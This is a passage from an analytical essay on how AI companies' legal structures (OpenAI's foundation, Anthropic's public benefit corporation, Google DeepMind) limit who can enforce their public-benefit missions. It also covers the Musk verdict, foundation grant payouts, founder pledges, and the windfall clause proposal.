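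The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed both claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed with them. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when a plaintiff knew of a breach.

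### What the verdict decided about charitable promises

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", while Molo called the time limit a technical defense. Savitt was right that the jurors hadn't believed Musk's account of when he knew. But they made no finding on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. They also didn't decide on the defense that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away OpenAI's staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

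The dispute was partly about whether Musk had been in a position to know about the conduct he sued over, and he lost partly because OpenAI had created its for-profit business in public. The verdict therefore doesn't fit his claim, in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" if they could keep it quiet for a few years. The time limit on his claims doesn't apply to the attorney general. California law gives that office ten years to sue over charitable assets, so it could in principle challenge the 2019 structure until 2029.

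The verdict makes private enforcement look less promising. Musk had given more money than almost anyone could, had sat on the board, and could afford years of litigation, yet he didn't get a ruling on the central question. Most donors have less money, less evidence and no rival company to motivate them. If they wait to see whether a charity's business benefits humanity, they may miss the deadline to sue.

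Even if Musk had won completely on the merits, OpenAI might not have shared its profits more widely. The terms he said he had attached were about open source and nonprofit status. Neither obliges a charity to pay the public anything, and companies that used its free technology could keep everything they earned from it.

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Stockholders can sue if a public benefit corporation's directors neglect their duty to balance. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 percent.

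This makes a listing important for enforcement. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2 percent is worth $25 billion, which only very large investors or a big group of employees could assemble. Because Anthropic is listed, its stockholders need only $2 million in stock, or about 18,000 shares at the price when trading opened. Without the listing, the threshold at a value of $2 trillion would have been $40 billion, which is 20,000 times larger.

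A charity or a university endowment could easily own $2 million of Anthropic stock, but winning a lawsuit would be harder than bringing one. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts haven't yet defined what the balance requires, and the statute protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Directors would seldom have to pay damages, since a failure to balance doesn't by itself count legally as disloyalty or bad faith. The most realistic remedy is a court order requiring the board to reconsider, and the board could then reach the same decision.

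Getting reliable evidence is another problem. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require an outside auditor to check the report. Greg Curtis told Latsonas that the legal form gives boards considerable leeway in how they report on themselves. Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia.

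Stockholders also have little financial incentive to enforce the mission. A stockholder who sues to make Anthropic give away more of its profits would be reducing the return on the same shares that give them standing to sue. The board's duty to balance also covers stockholders' financial interests, so investors could use section 367 to sue a board for giving away too much.

### Contract partners and tax authorities

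Companies that sign contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic can enforce those contracts, but usually only for their own benefit. Microsoft could sue for the technology or payments OpenAI had promised it. Microsoft had no duty to defend the old profit cap on the public's behalf, and it profited when the cap was removed.

The contracts that most help the mission give the Foundation its safety powers and free support from OpenAI Group. If the company refuses to honor them, the Foundation can sue, but most of its directors would have to approve a lawsuit against a company they also direct. A government could be a more independent contract partner. If it bought AI systems on condition that the company charge schools a low price, it could enforce that condition itself.

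The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can penalize insiders who take too much from the OpenAI Foundation, or end the Foundation's tax exemption. Anyone may send the IRS a complaint, but nobody outside the government can make it act. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged a tax ruling that let hospitals keep their exemption while giving less free care. The Supreme Court held that the patients had no standing to sue, because a stricter ruling might not have gotten them treated.

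Tax penalties are also a poor way to spread gains. An insider who took too much has to return the excess to the charity, which helps, but ending the Foundation's tax exemption would mostly send its money to the Treasury. Neither penalty limits what OpenAI Group may pay outside stockholders who bought their shares at a fair price. Anthropic and Alphabet are not charities, so they have no charitable exemption to lose.

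### Misleading statements

Consumer law applies to all three companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads reasonable customers about something likely to affect their choices. California's attorney general can bring similar cases under state law, and customers who have lost money can sue.

A slogan about benefiting humanity would be hard to challenge under consumer law, because it concerns the future, can't be proven false today, and is the kind of general claim that courts usually excuse as puffery. A specific claim is easier to challenge. If a company advertised that a tenth of every subscription went to poor countries and then kept the money, customers could check the accounts and demand refunds. Consumer law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to keep its promises vague.

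Private lawsuits under securities law discourage unexpected generosity more than broken promises to share. People who buy stock can sue over a false statement that mattered to its price, but generally only if they lost money. If a company told investors it would give 5 percent of its shares to the public and then didn't, the other stockholders would end up with more of the company, so they would struggle to show a loss. If it instead gave away 20 percent without warning and its share price fell, they would have a much better case. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, so it could pursue the broken promise if it thought investors had cared about it.

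### Does the legal structure make a difference?

In her study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque based her view that the three companies behave alike on a comparison of each one's legal form with its conduct. OpenAI has changed its form twice, so it can also be compared with itself over time. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) concludes that structure alone doesn't make AI companies live up to their missions, because it can't withstand financial pressure. She expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put mission first.

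Three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same researchers, chips and investors. Similar conduct might mean that their structures have no effect, or that competition hides a modest one. The comparison also can't show what OpenAI would have done without a charity in control, though its first restructuring plan suggests it would have left the nonprofit with less.

The structures clearly do affect who can go to court:

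| Possible enforcer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, over charitable assets | Yes, through the Foundation | No parent charity | No parent charity |
| Stockholders, over the duty to balance | Owners of 2 percent, about $25 billion | Owners of $2 million in shares | No such duty |
| Tax authorities, over insiders' gains from a charity | Yes, at the Foundation | No | No |
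| Consumer regulators, over misleading claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control and got a larger stake because the attorneys general had power over it as a charity. They had no comparable power over Anthropic or Google. This suggests that a company's structure can matter a great deal when it gives an outsider the right to intervene and the outsider is willing to use it. That is consistent with Lévesque's finding, which is about structure alone.

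Lévesque recommends that advocates who want to hold the companies to their word use shareholder activism and the stricter accountability rules for listed companies. Listed companies must publish audited accounts and disclose important risks, so outsiders can see how much goes to staff, suppliers, investors and gifts. Activists who own shares can also question managers and propose resolutions. But at Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote is enough to defeat such a resolution, and at OpenAI, the Foundation would still choose the directors after a listing. Activist shareholders would therefore have to rely mainly on embarrassing the company in public, which people who own no shares can also do.

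## What has been given so far

Outsiders have few ways to enforce the mission, so the public's gains have depended mostly on what the companies and their owners chose to give away and how they priced their products. Giving is easy to overstate because a donor can announce a sum years before anyone receives it. A pledge only expresses an intention, and even a grant, which commits a particular sum to a particular recipient, is paid later.

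### What the OpenAI Foundation has pledged, granted and paid

The OpenAI Foundation's largest pledge is the $25 billion that Taylor announced in October 2025 for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. He gave no timetable, and OpenAI declined to give one to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly toward the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take at least 25 years to fulfill.

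The Foundation has granted much less than $25 billion, but the amount is growing quickly. It gave $7.5 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg figure that The Chronicle of Philanthropy cites, and about $41 million in 2025. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report on the latest filing, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out several hundred million. The Foundation therefore reached its $1 billion target about four months early if approved grants count, but not if only payments count.

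### Who gets the grants

Almost all of the 2025 money went to American community groups through the People-First AI Fund. The first round gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported. A second round, announced in October in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), gives $50 million to 163 organizations in 35 states and Washington, D.C., or about $307,000 each. Its recipients include a legal aid office in Bakersfield and a jazz workshop in Nashville. Recipients may use any company's AI or none, so the fund isn't simply a way to find customers for ChatGPT.

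The grants don't seem to depend on being friendly to OpenAI either. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition and still received $450,000. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities.

Medical research gets larger sums. In the spring of 2026, Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $100 million for six research institutions. Some of this work is on treatments whose patents have expired, such as lithium orotate and the older shingles vaccine. Some evidence suggests that both might help against Alzheimer's, but a company has little reason to pay for a clinical trial of a drug that its competitors could then sell. A charity can pay for such trials, and patients who never use OpenAI's products would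 benefit.

Most of the recipients the Foundation has named are in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population. Location matters less for research than for services. The legal aid office helps people in one California county, while a laboratory in Seattle could discover a drug that helps patients in Lagos, provided they can get it. The Foundation also has a program aimed directly at poorer countries. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* describes using AI weather forecasts to help farmers in low- and middle-income countries decide when to plant, fertilize and harvest.

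OpenAI's business has also given abroad. The company and the Gates Foundation together committed $50 million to help African clinics use AI, starting in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*). They hope to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, or $50,000 per clinic. The $50 million includes technology, technical support and the Gates Foundation's contribution, so OpenAI's cash cost could be far lower. The Gates Foundation has also announced a $200 million partnership with Anthropic. In August, OpenAI chose research groups in the United States, Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea for grants to study AI's economic and social effects (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026).

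### The 5 percent rule

The $1 billion plan is about 0.6 percent of the $167 billion in assets that the Foundation reported for the end of 2025. Critics compare this with the 5 percent that American private foundations must pay out each year, which would be about $8.4 billion for the Foundation. The $167 billion includes $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Without those rights, 5 percent would be about $7 billion.

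Congress introduced a payout requirement in 1969, partly because wealthy donors could take a tax deduction at once and leave the money in a foundation indefinitely. The rule covers private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax equal to 30 percent of the shortfall. If the rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation and it paid $1 billion of a required $8.4 billion, the tax would be about $2.2 billion.

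But the rule doesn't apply to public charities, which usually have many donors or earn fees for their services. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, despite its name. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it kept that status after the recapitalization.

The comparison with $8.4 billion is also somewhat unfair for a first year. A private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay each year's amount, so it would owe the $8.4 billion for 2026 by the end of 2027. The Foundation held its new shares for only 65 days in 2025, and 5 percent for that period would have been roughly $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. Several hundred million in payments would still fall short, but by much less than the comparison suggests.

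The Foundation might also lose control of OpenAI if it were reclassified as a private foundation. A private foundation and its insiders together generally can't hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, and the Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. So the rules that would force it to give more could also take away its power over the company's prices and safety decisions. Congress could avoid this by extending only the payout requirement to very large public charities.

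### Is the Foundation too slow?

Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalization, and still had no chief executive in September. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the first round of community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

OpenAI's forecasts make the delay harder to defend. Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Taylor had presented the Foundation's access to money before AGI as an advantage of the recapitalization, but the Foundation loses that advantage if the money stays in shares until after AGI arrives.

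The Foundation's best defense is that it had to build a staff before it could spend well. Fortune (2026) reported that, along with the $1 billion plan, it intended to build up its capacity as a funder. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on diseases, had overseen more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. A team that barely existed would have had to pay out about 17 times that sum to spend $8.4 billion in a year. A funder in such a hurry would probably pay for a lot of weak research, and a bigger budget wouldn't shorten the wait for a disease to progress in a clinical trial.

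This explains a slow start in medicine better than a slow start overall. Programs that vaccinate children or give cash to poor households already have staff and years of evidence, so the Foundation could have given some of them several hundred million dollars without building a research team first. It has instead chosen causes connected with AI, which need more specialist judgment.

Another defense is that the Foundation would do better to keep its shares while they are rising. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At that rate, shares worth $1 billion at the recapitalization would have been worth $2.5 billion 13 months later, but the real figure is lower because part of the increase came from new investors' cash. Still, it turned out that the Foundation's remaining shares can pay for many more grants now than they could have in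 2025.

The shares could also lose value. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months, at about $50 billion, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. Members of EyesOnOpenAI want the Foundation to diversify in case the AI boom ends. The Foundation could sell some shares when it has the chance and invest the proceeds elsewhere, without giving money away any faster. Its control of OpenAI doesn't depend on those shares.

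A higher payout wouldn't necessarily use up the endowment. If the Foundation's assets earned 8 percent a year, it could pay out 5 percent and the assets would still grow by about 3 percent. At a payout of 0.6 percent, they would double in about ten years. The need to hire explains much of the low payout in the first year, but it will be a much weaker excuse if the Foundation is still paying out 0.6 percent in the third.

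### Gifts the company might have made anyway

In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a national nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, also founding partners, appeared to pay from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have joined on the same terms, the Foundation's money mainly helped the company's other shareholders. Based on the Foundation's 26% stake in October 2025, a $100 million gift from the company would cost the other shareholders $74 million and the Foundation $26 million. When the Foundation makes the gift itself, it pays the whole $100 million.

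The Foundation could reply that lost jobs are central to its mission and that a charity should not leave the problem to corporate donors. In March, Taylor listed jobs and economic impact among its programs. But the OpenAI Foundation's website now lists life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy as its three priority programs, so RAISE US may be one of its main contributions on jobs. Even so, it is hard to see why the charity should pay when the shareholders of OpenAI's competitors did.

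Catherine Bracy, of EyesOnOpenAI, goes further and calls the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. That seems too broad, because OpenAI Group would have had little commercial reason to pay for a trial of lithium orotate. The criticism applies better to the Foundation's plan to fund independent safety testing of AI models. OpenAI Group could pay for tests of its own models as a business cost, as car makers do with crash tests. But the Foundation's money could also pay for testing other companies' models and for basic research that no single company would fund.

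### Anthropic's founders and employees

At Anthropic, the largest promises to charity come from shareholders. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $27 billion at the price when trading opened in November. Eighty percent of their combined holdings would be about $150 billion, nearly as much as the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

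This is a personal pledge, and the company has no duty to make the founders keep it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity relied on it, for example by starting construction on a building. But a general promise to give away most of a fortune doesn't identify a recipient who could sue. A founder who broke the pledge would be embarrassed and might anger colleagues, but probably wouldn't be sued. Sam Altman has made a similar promise by signing the Giving Pledge, a public commitment by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Its organizers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

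Once founders or employees transfer shares to a charity, they can't take the shares back, even if they still advise on how to use the money. Some charities already own Anthropic stock, so some gifts are already complete.

Amodei also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic had committed to matching their donations. In job advertisements from 2023, the company offered to give three shares for every one an employee donated, up to half of their grant. An employee with a $1 million grant could donate $500,000, Anthropic would add $1.5 million, and the charity would receive $2 million. In later advertisements, the company offered to match donations one for one, up to a quarter of the grant. The same employee could then have $250,000 matched, and the charity would receive $500,000.

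When Anthropic matches donations, an employee's personal gift can oblige the company to give too. If the match is part of the employee's contract, the employee can hold Anthropic to it, and all stockholders share the cost. But Anthropic owes the match to its staff, who also choose the causes. The public has no say in whether the money goes to malaria treatment or AI safety research.

Anthropic's own largest promise is the Public Benefit Fund. Its 5 percent stake in the company would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation, but the public receives nothing until the fund makes a gift.

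### What investors and employees have received

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. The sale was worth about 160 times what the Foundation gave away that year. The employees had earned their shares as pay, often when the company's success was very uncertain, so the sale wasn't a windfall in the way a gift would be. Still, OpenAI was able to arrange for insiders to cash in billions of dollars of shares long before a stock market listing.

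The much larger return is unrealized. When the recapitalization took effect, shareholders other than the Foundation owned 74 percent of OpenAI, or about $370 billion. At the valuation of November 2026, 74 percent is worth $925 billion. Part of the increase is not profit, because some investors paid for new shares, and a fall in the price could wipe out much of it, but no comparable sum has gone to people without shares.

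### What users have received

The best evidence that ordinary people have gained a lot comes from estimates of consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. In a Wall Street Journal article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimate that generative AI produced $97 billion of it in the United States in 2024. They found that people would want $98 on average to go without the technology for a month. Multiplying this by about 82 million users and 12 months gives roughly $97 billion.

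By their account, the leading companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. Users therefore got about 93 percent of the combined value. The companies' share of about 7 percent resembles William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators at first capture around 7 percent of the gain, although he measured profit and the $7 billion is revenue before costs.

The $97 billion may overstate the benefit. Some of the value may be defensive. A student might demand $98 to give up AI only because classmates would keep using it, and might ask for much less if the whole class gave it up together. The estimate also doesn't subtract losses such as those of a translator whose clients now use a chatbot. Even if the true figure is half as large, users gained more in a year than OpenAI's charity has pledged to give with no deadline.

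Those users were all in the United States, but use has spread well beyond it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week by July 2025, equal to around a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI, which took part in the research, reported that use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though rapid growth from a low level can still leave a wide gap. In its Economic Index of September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's use was about 4.6 times what its population would predict, and Nigeria's was about a fifth of what its population would predict.

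Price explains part of the gap. A $20 monthly subscription is a minor expense for a Singaporean office worker but a large part of many Nigerians' income. OpenAI and Anthropic offer free versions with lower limits. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, and later that year it offered new subscribers 12 months of the plan for free. These offers benefit Indian users, but they are also an ordinary way to win a large market, and OpenAI can end them. OpenAI may also earn money from free users, since it announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements on its free version in the United States.

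Free access doesn't help people who can't get online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Others lack access for political reasons. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its products in mainland China, which has about 1.4 billion people.

Google DeepMind's most widely shared product is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. DeepMind and a European research institute published predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. A biologist in Nairobi can use it on the same terms as one in London, without waiting for a grant from Alphabet.

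### Who has received what

The amounts below can't be added together because they cover different periods and some are for useful help from a chatbot, which a family can't use to pay rent.

| Who | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Charities and researchers, from the OpenAI Foundation | $41 million in 2025, then several hundred million in 2026 | Grants, mostly in the United States |
| Current and former OpenAI employees | $6.6 billion in October 2025 | Cash from one share sale |
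| OpenAI's shareholders other than the Foundation | About $925 billion in November 2026 | Share value on paper |
| American users of generative AI | About $97 billion in 2024 | Value from using all companies' products |
| Causes that Anthropic's founders will choose | About $150 billion at November's opening price | Personal pledge |

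## The windfall clause

AI companies and their founders were free to keep almost everything they have given so far. A windfall clause would make giving a contractual obligation, signed before anyone knows which company will become enormously rich. An AI company would promise to donate part of its future profits, but only if they grow so large that nothing short of an economic transformation could have produced them.

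O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with proposing it first. OpenAI helped fund the report, and its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, gave an OpenAI email address.

Unlike the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic, the contract would state how much the company owes (premise 2), bind the directors (premise 3), and give an outside body the right to collect the money and sue for it (premise 4). O'Keefe and colleagues call this body the distributor.

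### What a company would owe

The obligation would depend on a company's yearly profit, before income tax, as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in that year. World product is now roughly $120 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four brackets, as an illustration and not a firm proposal. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. If *p* is the profit and *W* is world product, the company owes:

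| Profit as a share of world product | Profit at today's world product | Rate in this bracket | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Up to $120 billion | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 percent | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.001*W*) |
| 1 to 10 percent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 percent | 0.00009*W* + 0.2 × (*p* − 0.01*W*) |
| Over 10 percent | Over $12 trillion | 50 percent | 0.01809*W* + 0.5 × (*p* − 0.1*W*) |

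A company with a profit of $200 billion would pay 1 percent of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay 1 percent of the $1.08 trillion in the second bracket, or $10.8 billion, and 20 percent of the last $800 billion, or $160 billion.

| Yearly profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4 percent |
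| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | 8.5 percent |

If $170.8 billion were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $21, which wouldn't replace anyone's wages. Giving it only to the world's 800 million poorest people would provide about $210 each, which would help them a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the money could act as "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to AI. A sum this size could do that only if the distributor insured a fairly small group.

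The 1 percent bracket is designed to raise little money. It lets the company and the distributor practice while the stakes are low, and a company that had made small payments for years would find it hard to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits large enough to reach this bracket. Alphabet earned more than $130 billion after tax in 2025, so it would now owe something too. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, and its profit would have to reach 24 times that to trigger the 20 percent rate.

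The thresholds apply to each company separately. Suppose five companies each earn $1.08 trillion. Together they would owe only $48 billion on $5.4 trillion, or 0.9 percent, while a single company with the same total would owe about $851 billion, or 16 percent. These brackets therefore suit an industry with one dominant company, and would raise much less from an industry of close rivals like today's.

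### Why the trigger follows the world economy

A trigger in fixed dollars could become badly outdated if AI speeds up growth. If world product rose tenfold, a $2 trillion profit would be a much smaller share of the economy. The clause sets its thresholds as shares of world product, so the company would then owe $8 billion on that profit instead of $170.8 billion.

This makes sense if growth reaches most people, because they then need less help. But if growth went mainly to the owners of land, energy or computer chips, the company's obligation would fall even though most people were no better off.

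### Why signing early should be cheap

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper with the same title, estimates the cost of signing early. Its example is a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, when gross world product might be $268 trillion. If the company earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion every year. Money due decades from now is worth much less today, so the estimate discounts the payments by 10 percent for each year of waiting, which brings the present value of all future payments to about $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives an expected cost of $649 million.

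For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year in the same 2010 dollars. The clause looks even cheaper because its $649 million cost covers all future years, while Gilead's figure covers only one. However, the calculation discounts future payments slightly too much. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, while investors who want a 10 percent return would divide by 1.1, which raises the cost to about $1.1 billion.

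A leading AI company would face a much higher cost today. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance, a figure invented for illustration, of earning $2 trillion a year from 2036 onward, and world product stays at $120 trillion. The expected cost of signing now is about $72 billion, or 6 percent of OpenAI's November valuation. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this kind of change and called the project time-sensitive, because a company with a clear prospect of windfall profits would be less willing to sign.

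According to "The Windfall Clause," a signer can expect in return goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring, and some protection from heavy taxes or nationalization. The paper's historical example of the last motive is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

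*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies never share profits voluntarily. If a company gives its workers a dollar, they spend a fraction λ of it in the industry, and the company, as one of *N* equal companies, gets back only λ/*N*. With five companies and workers who spend half, that is 10 cents. The model covers sharing with workers and includes only extra sales as a return. A company that signed a windfall clause would have to be counting on goodwill, recruitment or political safety, which are hard to measure.

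### How the clause differs from OpenAI's profit cap

The clause takes part of a company's profit in each windfall year, so investors earn a little less in those years, but their total return has no limit. OpenAI's old profit cap limited each investor's total return and left anything above that limit to the nonprofit.

Two hypothetical companies show how much this matters. Both pay out $2 trillion in total, but one earns it over ten years and the other in a single year. The example again assumes fixed claims of $110 billion for the cap.

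| How the company earns $2 trillion | Owed under the clause | Left for the nonprofit under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion a year for ten years | $8 billion | $1.89 trillion |
| All in one year | $170.8 billion | $1.89 trillion |

The cap would have given away far more in both cases. But OpenAI could put off any payout by reinvesting its cash, whereas the clause applies to profit whether or not the company pays it out. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a possible hybrid, in which dividends above a fixed total per share would go to the distributor. Oddly, some stockholders would eventually own shares that could never pay another dividend.

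### Whether directors may sign

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must justify a gift as good for the company. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' informed and disinterested decisions, even when the benefit is as vague as goodwill. Delaware courts use the federal tax deduction for corporate giving, which is capped at 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide to whether a gift is reasonable in size.

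The courts have applied this test leniently. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7 percent of a company's net income or more than 15 percent. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

With world product at $120 trillion, the illustrative clause would take more than 10 percent of profit once profit passed about $2.3 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors signed it. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook gave its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. In hindsight that was absurdly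 high pay for running a small startup, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them.

The comparison is imperfect, since companies grant stock options in return for work and get nothing so definite from a donation. The argument also gets weaker as windfall profits become more likely, so OpenAI's directors could not rely on it as safely as a board could in 2020. But as public benefit corporations, OpenAI Group and Anthropic could defend signing the clause more easily than Alphabet, whose directors could rely only on the business judgment rule.

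Stockholders who objected to a windfall clause would have to sue early. Delaware courts generally allow about three years for such claims, and in *Kahn v. Seaboard* the court held that the time runs from the signing of a contract, not from each payment under it. A time limit like the one that defeated Musk would therefore bar suits by stockholders who waited to see whether the windfall arrived.

### Making the promise binding

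Courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift. A contract needs consideration, meaning each side gives the other something of value. The distributor could provide it by promising to set up aid programs and publicize the company's generosity.

Even if there were no consideration, the distributor could argue that it had relied on the promise. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, gives the example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two. The university has continued its fundraising campaign in reliance on the promise, so the donor's estate owes the rest. The Restatement also treats pledges to charities as binding without proof of reliance, but California and New York require that someone acted on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor would meet this requirement.

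Unlike the pledges of Anthropic's founders, a windfall clause would name a recipient that could sue, because the distributor receiving the money would be a party to the contract from the start.

### Profit that moves or never appears

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It might record its profits in a subsidiary, so the clause would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It might try to pay the money to stockholders as dividends first, but Delaware allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, and a payment due under the clause is a debt.

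These safeguards don't help if the owners' gains never appear as profit. A clause based on profit would have taken nothing from the paper gains of Anthropic's owners in November, because the company had reported an operating loss. A company can also keep its profit low for years by spending heavily on computing, and its share price will still rise if investors expect the spending to increase later profits.

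O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the obligation on market value instead. Managers can't easily understate market value without angering stockholders, but the company might owe money in a year when it made no money. Paying in new shares instead of cash would solve that problem.

A company could also sell its most promising AI to a buyer that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so stockholders would lose by accepting less than the AI was worth. This is persuasive for an ordinary cash sale. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a sale without cash. The company exchanges a division for shares in the buyer and passes those shares to its own stockholders. The stockholders still own the future profits through the buyer, which never signed the clause.

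### The remedies problem

The distributor could sue over such a sale, but the law student doubts that an English court would award it much. English courts try to compensate the injured party for its loss, and if that loss depends on future events, they reduce the award to reflect the odds. If they consider the chance "remote speculation", they award nothing.

Suppose managers privately believe that a division has an 80 percent chance of triggering a single payment of $170.8 billion, while a judge puts the chance at 2 percent. The distributor's expected loss is about $137 billion by the managers' estimate, but the judge would award about $3.4 billion. The company would then save a lot of money by breaking its promise and paying the damages, which lawyers call efficient breach.

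A court can sometimes order a company to do what it promised instead of paying damages. English courts often refuse to do this when the promise was to pay money, and they won't do it when the promise was purely a gift or when an honest third party has already bought the asset. The post recommends several changes to the contract:

- A panel of experts would estimate the chance of a windfall in place of the judge.
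- Both sides would agree in advance that a windfall is not remote speculation, though a court might strike this out as a penalty.
- The company would owe a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something the distributor can't buy elsewhere.

The problem is narrower than the post's title suggests. Once a company has reported a $2 trillion profit, nobody needs to guess the odds of a windfall, and the law student sees no difficulty in recovering a payment that is already due. The danger is that the company escapes its obligation in the years before. Giving the distributor ordinary shares at signing would largely prevent this, since it would be entitled to the same payout as any other stockholder. But signing, which is now cheap, would then impose a real and immediate cost on the company's owners.

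### A company too powerful to sue

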